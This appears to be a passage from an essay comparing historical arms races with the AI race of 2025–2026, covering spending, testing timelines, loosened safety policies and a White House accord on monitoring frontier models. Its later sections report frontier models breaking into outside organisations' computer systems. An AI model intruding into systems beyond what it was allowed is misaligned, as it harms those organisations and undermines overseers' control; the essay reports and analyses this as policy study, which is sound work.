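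## Past arms races: what was at stake, what effort bought and how they ended

The fourth premise of the argument for unusual intensity is that past arms races offered little or no prospect of a decisive advantage or increasing returns. Four famous races provide a test: the British-German naval race, the race for atomic and hydrogen bombs, the missile race and the race to the Moon. Belief in a decisive weapon was important in at least two of them. Yet none cost Britain or the United States more than about 3 per cent of national output a year.

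### How scholars define and explain arms races

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or mutual fears. He therefore excludes the large US naval build-up of the 1880s and 1890s, which was not directed at any particular rival. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring use a stricter definition, reserving the term for states that are building up arms at or near full effort. Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016) recommended this framework to the contributors to *Arms Races in International Politics*.

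The broader definition, in which rivals build up military power in response to one another, is better for comparing intensity because it does not exclude mild races. It also covers wartime races, including the one for the first atomic bomb. The race to the Moon fits only loosely because, although the rockets were closely related to missiles, neither side expected a Moon landing to strengthen its armed forces.

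Historians explain arms races in three main ways, which often apply together. New technology may create weapons that no government dares to ignore. Domestic politics may favour a build-up because manufacturers, ambitious officers or voters want it. Or each state may arm because the other does.

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson turned the last of these explanations into equations. If x and y are the arms spending of two states, then

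rate of change of x = r·y − f·x + g

and the same equation with x and y exchanged describes the other state. Here r is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, f is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g is a grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If r is below f, two identical states settle at a spending level of g/(f − r). With f = 1 and g = 10, they each spend 20 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9. If r is above f, they never settle, and spending grows without limit.

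Richardson tested this on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The part above £194 million roughly doubled every year, as the equations imply when r is above f. But five annual totals are very little evidence, and Richardson chose the £194 million figure to fit them. David Stevenson, in the volume by Mahnken and colleagues, attributes the acceleration largely to Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan and to a series of crises in the Mediterranean and the Balkans. In Richardson's terms, g was rising, which could produce the same curve without a high r. Richardson also assumes that a state always answers more arms with more arms, whereas in a Tullock contest the best reply to very heavy spending is to spend less.

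Huntington separated races in quantity, where each side adds more of what it already has, from races in quality, where one side introduces a new kind of weapon. He thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war, and that the danger of war fell the longer a race went on. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor calculated that the races on Huntington's list that ended in war had lasted about 5 years on average, compared with 20 for those that petered out. This difference is weaker support for the claim about duration than it looks, because a war cuts a race short.

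Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a state should arm if a build-up is the best way to protect itself, even if war may follow. In later work he argued that arming makes more sense when attack is easier than defence, or when new technology makes a state's existing weapons obsolete. So a race can be intense without either side making a mistake.

### The British-German naval race, 1906–1914

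According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a German fleet about two thirds the size of Britain's to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. Britain would still be able to win a war, but would lose so many ships that France or Russia could threaten it afterwards. Britain had more to lose than Germany because it imported most of its grain, and an enemy that controlled the sea could starve it.

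A rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 shows how Tirpitz's plan was supposed to work. If every ship can fire at every enemy ship, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. A British fleet of 30 could sink a German fleet of 20 and have about 22 ships left (√(30² − 20²)). Losing about a quarter of its fleet would endanger Britain only if other naval powers were hostile, but Huntington points out that the German build-up drove Britain towards France and Russia.

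By Lanchester's rule, doubling the number of ships quadrupled a fleet's fighting strength, so extra ships brought increasing returns in battle. Larger ships were good value too. Matthew Seligmann, in his chapter for Mahnken and colleagues, gives the cost of HMS *Dreadnought* as £1.78 million and that of HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, eight years later, as £3.01 million. The newer ship cost 69 per cent more but could fire more than twice the weight of shells in one broadside. However, some of that improvement came from better engineering over those years, and Germany was improving its ships as well.

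The British naval budget rose from £36.8 million in 1904–5 to £48.7 million in 1913–14. National output rose almost as fast, to roughly £2.5 billion, so the navy's share stayed just under 2 per cent. Germany's naval budget doubled between 1905 and 1914, from 233 to 479 million marks, but was still only about 0.9 per cent of national output. Germany found the race so hard to afford mainly for political reasons. The central government had great difficulty raising new taxes, and it also had a large army to pay for.

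*Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It was faster than any earlier battleship and carried far more heavy guns, which made Britain's large stock of older ships much less valuable. Germany's first comparable ship entered service in October 1909. History Learning Site counts eight British and seven German dreadnought battleships by the end of that year, so Britain's lead in the new type had almost disappeared. British shipyards then restored the lead, and by 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, compared with Germany's 26.

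The Royal Navy had traditionally avoided innovations that would make its own ships obsolete, and relied on catching up quickly if another navy introduced one. This had worked against France. In May 1861 France had 15 armoured ships built or under construction and Britain had 7, but by 1866 Britain led by 19 to 13. Huntington concludes that a new technology favours the side with fewer weapons, at least for a while. Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, thought Britain should innovate first because it could build faster than anyone else. Each larger class of ship would then hurt Germany more than Britain. When Tirpitz asked through an intermediary in 1908 whether Britain would limit the size of ships and guns, Fisher refused.

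To compete, both navies gave up some safety or readiness. Tirpitz put money into ships at the expense of trained crews, and German fleet commanders complained that the fleet was ready for war only four months a year. The British built battlecruisers with thinner armour to make them faster, and some crews left safety doors open to load their guns faster. Three of these ships blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Unlike a disaster with advanced AI, these explosions endangered only the side that had taken the risk.

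The naval race slackened in 1912, when Germany cut the number of large warships it started each year from four to two and put more money into its army. 1914-1918-online judges that Britain had won almost as soon as the open race began, but that German naval leaders struggled to admit it until 1914. The race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, though it had left the two countries much more hostile and suspicious.

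### The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1955

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, would build one first. A German bomb might have decided the war. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to matter, and gave up control of the research. That June, German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. He gave them modest support, mostly for work on a reactor.

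The United States began its atomic bomb project for fear of losing a race with Germany. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, so the American effort grew most after the German one had largely stalled. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, one of the project's physicists, resigned because of this, but his colleagues carried on. Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. By then, the war with Japan and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union were other reasons to continue.

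The first atomic bombs cost far more than later ones. The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, more than four fifths of it for plants to make uranium and plutonium. It had exploded three bombs by then, at an average of over $600 million each. Once the plants existed, the American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 299 in 1950 and 2,422 in 1955. Returns to investment increased because the fixed cost of the plants was spread over more bombs.

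Making each bomb more powerful brought diminishing returns. The first full hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The area that a blast destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy, so the device would have destroyed about 80 times the area, or some 950 square kilometres, which is more than the land area of New York City. Any further increase in power would be wasted on most targets.

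Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. The Soviet Union probably made a larger sacrifice, since it was also rebuilding after the war had devastated it. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the Soviet project. The American project employed about 130,000 at its peak.

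The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the United States. The bomb closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. A month before the test, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. The lag for the hydrogen bomb was three years, counting only Soviet tests of the same two-stage type.

American restraint probably would not have prevented the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme, partly in the hope of setting an example, but President Truman decided to go ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet research on a hydrogen bomb had also begun before Truman's decision. Some of the steps that looked like reactions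 to the other side were therefore ones that each government would have taken anyway.

The haste endangered people who had no part in the race. The first Soviet plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists had also considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and their calculations led them to conclude that it could not. Rendall and colleagues are right that losing control to a superior intelligence would be a new danger, but scientists in an earlier race also had to rule out a disaster for all humanity.

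The race had no clear end. By 1955 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and the competition had begun to shift to missiles that could carry them.

### Why the American monopoly did not bring control

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not impose its will on the Soviet Union. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. There are three main explanations, which have different implications for AI.

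One explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. It had 13 in 1947, all unassembled, and only a few dozen bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that this would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. If this explanation is right, the atomic monopoly was never a decisive advantage, because it ended before the United States could turn a scientific lead into a large enough arsenal.

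Another explanation is restraint. Huntington recalls that a small but articulate group of Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. Truman rejected the idea, and a democracy that had just finished a world war was reluctant to start another.

The third is Soviet conventional strength. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war broke out, even if the United States bombed Soviet cities, so the Soviet Union in effect held Western Europe hostage. Stalin also took care not to look frightened, which made atomic threats less useful.

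The years after 1949 help to separate these explanations. In 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many, with few ways to deliver them to American cities. A shortage of bombs could no longer explain why the United States did not dictate terms, so restraint and the threat to Europe must have mattered as well. But by then the Soviet Union could also use nuclear weapons against America's allies, so this period cannot show clearly what the United States could have achieved with both a monopoly and a large arsenal.

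The shortage of bombs is the least discouraging explanation for someone who expects a decisive advantage from AI, because AI might speed up manufacturing as well as invention. Restraint is harder to dismiss, because a faster technology will not help a leader who is unwilling to do what domination requires.

### The missile race, to 1972

A long-range missile could carry a hydrogen bomb between continents in about half an hour, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a reliable defence against one. Each feared the other would build enough missiles to destroy its bombers on the ground. The Soviet Union successfully tested a long-range missile in August 1957, and two months later used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1962 at the latest.

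Politicians called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and America had more.

The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, blamed the arms race on an "action-reaction phenomenon" (quoted in Mahnken and colleagues) and said that the United States would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But the United States made many of its decisions to build after the satellites had revealed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Domestic politics explains part of this. Air Force generals wanted several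 thousand missiles and had powerful supporters in Congress, so a thousand could be seen as a compromise.

Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, argues that the greatest danger in a race to AGI may be a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could therefore be more stable. The history of the missile gap partly supports her view, because better information ended a dangerous misconception, though the build-up it had helped to start continued.

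Returns to adding warheads diminished steeply. In 1968 McNamara gave Congress estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union.

| Warheads arriving | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 72% |
| 400 | 76% |
| 800 | 77% |

Doubling the number of warheads from 400 to 800 would have hardly added to the damage to Soviet cities, and would have destroyed only one more percentage point of Soviet industry. But from 1970 the United States put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, so a single missile might destroy several Soviet missiles still in their silos. This made striking first more valuable.

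*Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) attributes 29 per cent of American military spending between 1940 and 1996 to nuclear weapons. If the share was the same in 1960, when the military took about 9 per cent of national output, nuclear forces cost roughly 2.6 per cent of output. The Soviet share is much less certain. In 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of total Soviet military spending to between 11 and 13 per cent of output.

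Each side matched the other's main advances within a few years. The United States first flew a missile over its full range 15 months after the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of land-based missiles about two or three years after the American number stopped growing, and it took about five years to match American missiles with several warheads.

In October 1960 Soviet commanders were rushing to test a new missile and kept technicians working around it after it had been fuelled. The missile exploded and killed at least 74 people, including the head of the Soviet missile forces. The United States kept some bombers in the air, armed with hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Several crashed, dropping or scattering their bombs in North Carolina, Spain and Greenland. None of the bombs caused a nuclear explosion, but if one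 had done so during a crisis and been mistaken for an attack, both superpowers would have been in danger.

The 1972 treaties limited defences against missiles and froze the number of launchers. By then each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so a further lead in launchers was worth little. The treaties did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the two sides continued to compete on that.

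### The race to the Moon

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit. Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win. A Moon landing suited him because it was so difficult that the Soviet lead in rockets would not decide the race. The prize was prestige, especially in countries that were choosing between the American and Soviet systems. Kennedy told the head of NASA in 1962, "I'm not that interested in space." The Soviet government did not commit to a landing until August 1964, and then divided its money between rival designers.

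Most of the prestige depended on landing on the Moon first, so a small lead could decide the contest. Extra spending was worth a great deal if it let a country land before its rival, and much less after the first landing. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and the agency later cancelled the last three Moon missions it had planned.

NASA spent about 0.75 per cent of American output in 1966. Apollo, the Moon programme, accounted for roughly half of that, and Stine puts its peak at 0.4 per cent of output, the same as the Manhattan Project's. A race for prestige thus took as large a share of the economy in its peak year as a race for a weapon that many expected to decide a world war. The share of output that a country spends may be a poor measure of how much it thinks is at stake, partly because spending is also limited by how much scientists and factories can usefully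 absorb.

The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik and put a man into orbit ten months after the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union never matched the Moon landing. Its giant rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972.

Both sides took risks with their crews. In 1964 Soviet engineers fitted three men into a capsule meant for one by leaving out the spacesuits and ejection seats. They also never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground before launching it. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three American astronauts in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and three months later a Soviet cosmonaut died in a spacecraft with many known faults. NASA then flew no crews for more than 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, and still reached the Moon first. The pause was possible because the Soviet programme was also in trouble.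 But by late 1968 reports of a planned Soviet flight around the Moon had helped persuade NASA to send Apollo 8 there, on a type of rocket that had never carried people.

After the American moon landing in July 1969, the Soviet government denied that it had been racing, and it abandoned its N1 moon rocket in 1974. It could give up because losing had damaged its prestige but not its security.

### The races compared

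The table gives the main figures for the four races. The shares of output are approximate, and the missile figure covers all American nuclear forces.

| Race | Share of national output | Time to match the leader | Returns to extra spending | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Britain 2%, Germany 0.9% (1913–14) | Just under 3 years | Increasing in battle | Germany slowed down in 1912 |
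| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | United States 0.4% (peak of Manhattan Project) | 4 years, then 3 | Increasing in production, diminishing in power | Turned into the missile race |
| Missiles | United States 2.6% (1960) | 1 to 5 years | Diminishing against cities | Treaties limited it in 1972 |
| Moon | United States 0.4% for Apollo, 0.75% for all of NASA (1966) | Never | High until the landing, then low | The United States won |

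The table shows that some earlier races did have increasing returns. Under Lanchester's rule they went to the larger fleet, and in the nuclear race they went to whoever had already paid for the bomb factories. But none of these races produced a product that could do the research for its own successor. Early computers came closest, because they helped to design the hydrogen bomb, which in turn gave governments a reason to pay for better computers. People still did the research, though, and the bombs themselves contributed nothing to it.

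The fourth premise has less support where it concerns the prize. Huntington observes that rivals usually concentrate on the one type of force they regard as decisive. His examples are battleships before the First World War, bombers and fighters before the Second, and nuclear weapons after it. Many leaders have therefore thought they were racing for a decisive weapon.

People have long believed that a new weapon could win or lose everything in a war, but even that is much less than a decisive advantage over every rival. Tirpitz wanted a better bargaining position, and Britain wanted to keep what it had. The atomic bomb came closest to the advantage that some people expect from AI, but few American leaders planned to use it to rule the world. If AI offers a bigger prize than every earlier weapon, it is because its holder might be able to disarm all rivals and stay ahead.

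Countries in past arms races sometimes hurried because they overestimated their rivals, as with the German bomb and the missile gap. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of secretly building faster than it had announced. In 1956 exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the US Air Force an extra $900 million. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

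Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The CIA expected the Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and in the 1930s the British government was slow to believe reports of German rearmament. So a record of false alarms is a reason to check claims about a rival carefully, but not to assume they are false.

### The trouble with famous cases

These four races are well known because they were intense, dramatic or important. They are a fair test of the claim that AI races will be more intense than *any* past arms race, because that claim must hold for even the most intense cases. But they are a poor guide to the typical arms race, so AI races could easily be more intense than average and still be less intense than these four.

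Some arms races also cost more than those in the table. Germany spent between a sixth and a fifth of its national output on its armed forces in 1938, many times the share that went to any of the programmes in the table. That paid to prepare a whole country for war, with large numbers of soldiers, tanks and aircraft, whereas the table covers single weapons or projects. Arms races can also strain small countries' finances more than large ones'. Argentina and Chile competed in warships until 1902, when the financial strain helped Britain to broker an agreement that froze new orders and reduced both fleets.

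A comparison of famous arms races leaves out rivalries that never became races. From 1865 to 1884, apart from two years of crisis, Britain spent between £9.5 million and £10.5 million a year on its navy, and France between £6.5 million and £7.5 million. They were old enemies with modern industries and improving ships, but neither tried to change the balance between them. Looking only at the famous races would therefore give the false impression that such conditions lead to a race.

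## The present AI race measured by the same yardsticks

In 2026, companies are spending about as large a share of national output on the AI race as governments spent on the most expensive of the four famous races. Governments are spending far less on AI. The table compares the AI race with those races on the five yardsticks of competitive intensity.

| Yardstick | AI companies | States |
|---|---|---|
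| Effort as a share of output | Higher than in every race but the missile race | Lower |
| Growth of effort | Higher than for battleships, similar to the Moon race, lower than for the first atomic bomb | Not comparable |
| Effort as a share of the prize | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Precautions given up | Lower in harm done so far, higher in danger accepted | Lower so far |
| Reaction to rivals | Higher | Lower |

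### What companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts Amazon's plans at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. The combined total of as much as $740 billion would raise the four companies' spending from about 1.3 to about 2.3 per cent of American output. Britain spent just under 2 per cent of its output on the Royal Navy before the First World War, and the United States spent about 2.6 per cent on its nuclear forces in 1960.

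Some of this money has little to do with the AI race. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies sell ordinary computing services. But the total leaves out researchers' pay and the spending of Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders of data centres. If those builders spend another $100 billion, the total will reach the missile race's 2.6 per cent. The choice of denominator matters more, because the four companies have customers all over the world, whereas only British taxpayers paid for the Royal Navy. Their planned spending is about 0.6 per cent of world output.

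Companies have spent much more than this competing with each other when there was no military prize. In the Railway Mania of the 1840s, British companies hurried to get Parliament's permission for new lines, sometimes only to keep a rival out of their territory. Construction spending reached about 7 per cent of national output in 1847. To match that share of American output, AI companies would have to spend about $2.3 trillion a year. The telecoms boom of the 1990s was smaller, with American telecoms companies spending roughly $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2 per cent of output, much of it on optical fibre along the same routes as their competitors'. The four technology companies passed that share in 2025.

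Both booms ended in crashes. British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. A high share of output therefore shows that investors expect a lot from a technology, but we cannot use it to distinguish an arms race from an investment boom.

### What governments spend

Very little of the American money comes from the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would be about 0.2 per cent of what the four large technology companies invested that year. The Pentagon also asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year. This is about 0.04 per cent of American output, a tenth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Secret budgets may contain more, but the government could hardly hide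 hundreds of billions of dollars.

The US government also helps indirectly. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once, which makes data centres cheaper to build. But the law covers every industry, so it is weak evidence of a race.

China spends less in total, but its government pays for a larger share. In June 2025, analysts at Bank of America expected Chinese AI capital spending of 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion), of which the government would supply up to 400 billion. The total was between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent of Chinese output, and the government's part was at most 0.3 per cent. If state spending grew by half in 2026, it would reach about the same share of output as the Manhattan Project. Public and private spending are hard to separate in China, though, because the state owns the large telecoms operators and local governments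 invest in data centres.

If a state can race through its companies, the American effort is 2.3 per cent of output. That figure is a good measure of what the United States could bring to a contest with China. It is a weaker measure of how hard the state is trying, because the companies would stop building if they expected to lose money, and the government has not offered to cover their losses.

### How fast the effort is growing

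If the four companies carry out their plans, their capital spending will grow by about 80 per cent in 2026. Britain's naval budget grew by about 3 per cent a year in the decade before 1914, and Germany's by about 8 per cent. The Moon race is the closest match, with NASA's spending growing by 78 per cent a year between 1961 and 1964. Spending on the Manhattan Project grew faster, nearly tripling in 1944.

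However, both American government projects started from almost nothing. NASA took five years to raise its share of national output by 0.6 percentage points, whereas the AI companies plan to add one percentage point in a single year.

Computing power is growing faster than spending because chips are improving. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it was growing about sixfold a year. The growth rate has therefore fallen, even though spending is higher than ever.

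Spending cannot grow by 80 per cent a year for long. Two more years at that rate would bring it to nearly 7 per cent of American output in 2028, about the share of national output that railway spending reached at the peak of the Railway Mania.

There is no reliable growth rate to compare for states, because neither government publishes a consistent data series for AI and the Chinese estimate covers only one year.

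### How much of the prize the race is using up

Nobody knows how large the prize (V) is, so nobody can say what share of it the rivals are spending. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These valuations can't stand in for V, because a valuation reflects the profit that investors expect after the company has paid for the race, averaged over winning and losing.

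Suppose two equal companies are in a Tullock contest and investors value each at $2 trillion. Each expects a net gain of V(2 − k)/4, where k is the contest exponent, so

V = $8 trillion / (2 − k)

If k is 1, the prize is $8 trillion and each company spends $2 trillion trying to win it. If k is 1.5, the prize is $16 trillion and each spends $6 trillion. The same valuation is therefore consistent with the companies together spending either half or three quarters of the prize's value.

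The same model gives a rough check on governments' rhetoric. If the US government thought that winning was worth a year of national output, about $32 trillion, and it faced an equal rival with k = 1, it should spend $8 trillion over the course of the race. Ten years at the Pentagon's $13.4 billion a year would come to less than 2 per cent of that. The four companies would spend $8 trillion in eleven years at their 2026 rate. The government may believe that private money makes public money unnecessary, or it may value winning much less than President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests.

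Gross spending also overstates the cost of the race. The Royal Navy sold HMS *Dreadnought* for scrap in 1921 for £44,000, about 2.5 per cent of her original cost. By contrast, a company that loses the race to build the best model can still rent its data centres to the winner. If three quarters of the 2026 spending would have been worthwhile without any rival, competition accounts for the other $185 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of American output. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it could be much lower. AI chips become outdated within about five years, while the Victorian railways carried trains for a century, so an overbuilt AI industry would leave less of lasting use.

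### Profit, cheap capital or a bubble

Spending on AI could be high even without a race. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and a monopolist facing the same demand would also be building data centres.

Easy access to capital may explain some of the rest. For years the largest technology companies earned more than they could find uses for, and could pay for expansion themselves. But by October 2026 the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. They now spend more than their businesses bring in, which makes them more dependent on lenders and shareholders.

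The boom could also be a bubble, in which investors buy shares because they expect to sell them at a higher price, and companies build because building raises their share price. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a race, because in both cases companies spend far ahead of their revenue and talk about the danger of being left behind.

The exit of a large competitor would separate these explanations, but none has left so far. Companies building for customers would carry on, and might build more to serve the competitor's former customers. Companies building to stay ahead would cut back, as the stronger side does in contest models when its rival weakens. In a bubble, all the companies would stop building at about the same time, when share prices fell.

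The best evidence so far of why companies are spending so much on AI is what their executives say. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. Executives want to justify their budgets to shareholders, but people also talk this way when they think a small delay could lose them the market. Their statements therefore suggest that rivalry accounts for a good part of the spending.

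### Shorter tests and looser promises

Miles Brundage, who wrote a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, pointed in 2025 to two signs that AI companies were cutting corners. They were giving testers less time before release, and some had written safety policies that would let them relax their safeguards if their rivals did.

The evidence on testing is strongest for OpenAI. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that the company had given its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One tester of GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made evaluation more efficient. Automated tests may speed up checks for known dangers, but people still need time to find dangers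 that nobody has written a test for. The parents of a teenager who killed himself have also sued OpenAI, alleging that it compressed the safety tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week to launch ahead of Google.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors were speeding ahead.

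There is a case for such clauses, because one company's restraint protects hardly anyone once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. But if every company has the same clause, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into outside systems. Basu notes that the report appeared while Sam Altman was on stage presenting new products. The dismissed warnings are better evidence of haste than the break-ins, because the executives chose to dismiss them, while accidents also happen to careful companies.

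In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development and predicts that this will increase competition among developers and nations.

### Companies that slowed down

There is also evidence of restraint. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but it kept raising private money.

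Anthropic made a larger sacrifice. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on AI capabilities.

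Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay does not bind its rivals, so the small effect fits Gan's model of the industry.

What Anthropic gave up, though, is a better measure of the race's intensity than what it achieved. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. A company that thought it would lose everything by falling 1.6 points behind would not have accepted the delay. Either falling behind is less damaging than executives suggest, or Anthropic is more worried about disaster than Kaplan's remarks in February implied.

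AI companies have given up less safety than earlier racers did, if measured by the harm caused. Most of the accidents they have disclosed are intrusions into other organisations' computers, which are minor compared with the radioactive contamination of rivers and the rocket explosions of earlier races. But by their own account, AI companies are accepting a greater danger. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers do encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but Amodei has said much the same elsewhere. The Manhattan Project's physicists had ruled out a disaster on that scale before their first test.

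### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the break-ins was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

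- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which could make it easier for them to hold back together.

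The text has fewer than 400 words. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and no means of holding a company liable. It also sets no limit on the speed of development. Microsoft, which builds its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, and no Chinese company took part. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies that signed were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

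Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it. Amodei called it "a start". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. The French lawyer Eric Barbry doubted that audits would prevent further break-ins, but thought companies could not simply ignore a public promise while calls for regulation were growing. The last paragraph of the Accord allows for its terms to be turned into law.

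Before the Accord, the government had arranged to test some models itself. Developers can voluntarily hand over a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials reportedly asked for models nearly ready to launch instead of early versions. This spares the companies delay, but any serious problem will turn up when it is most expensive to fix. The scheme seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry officials most.

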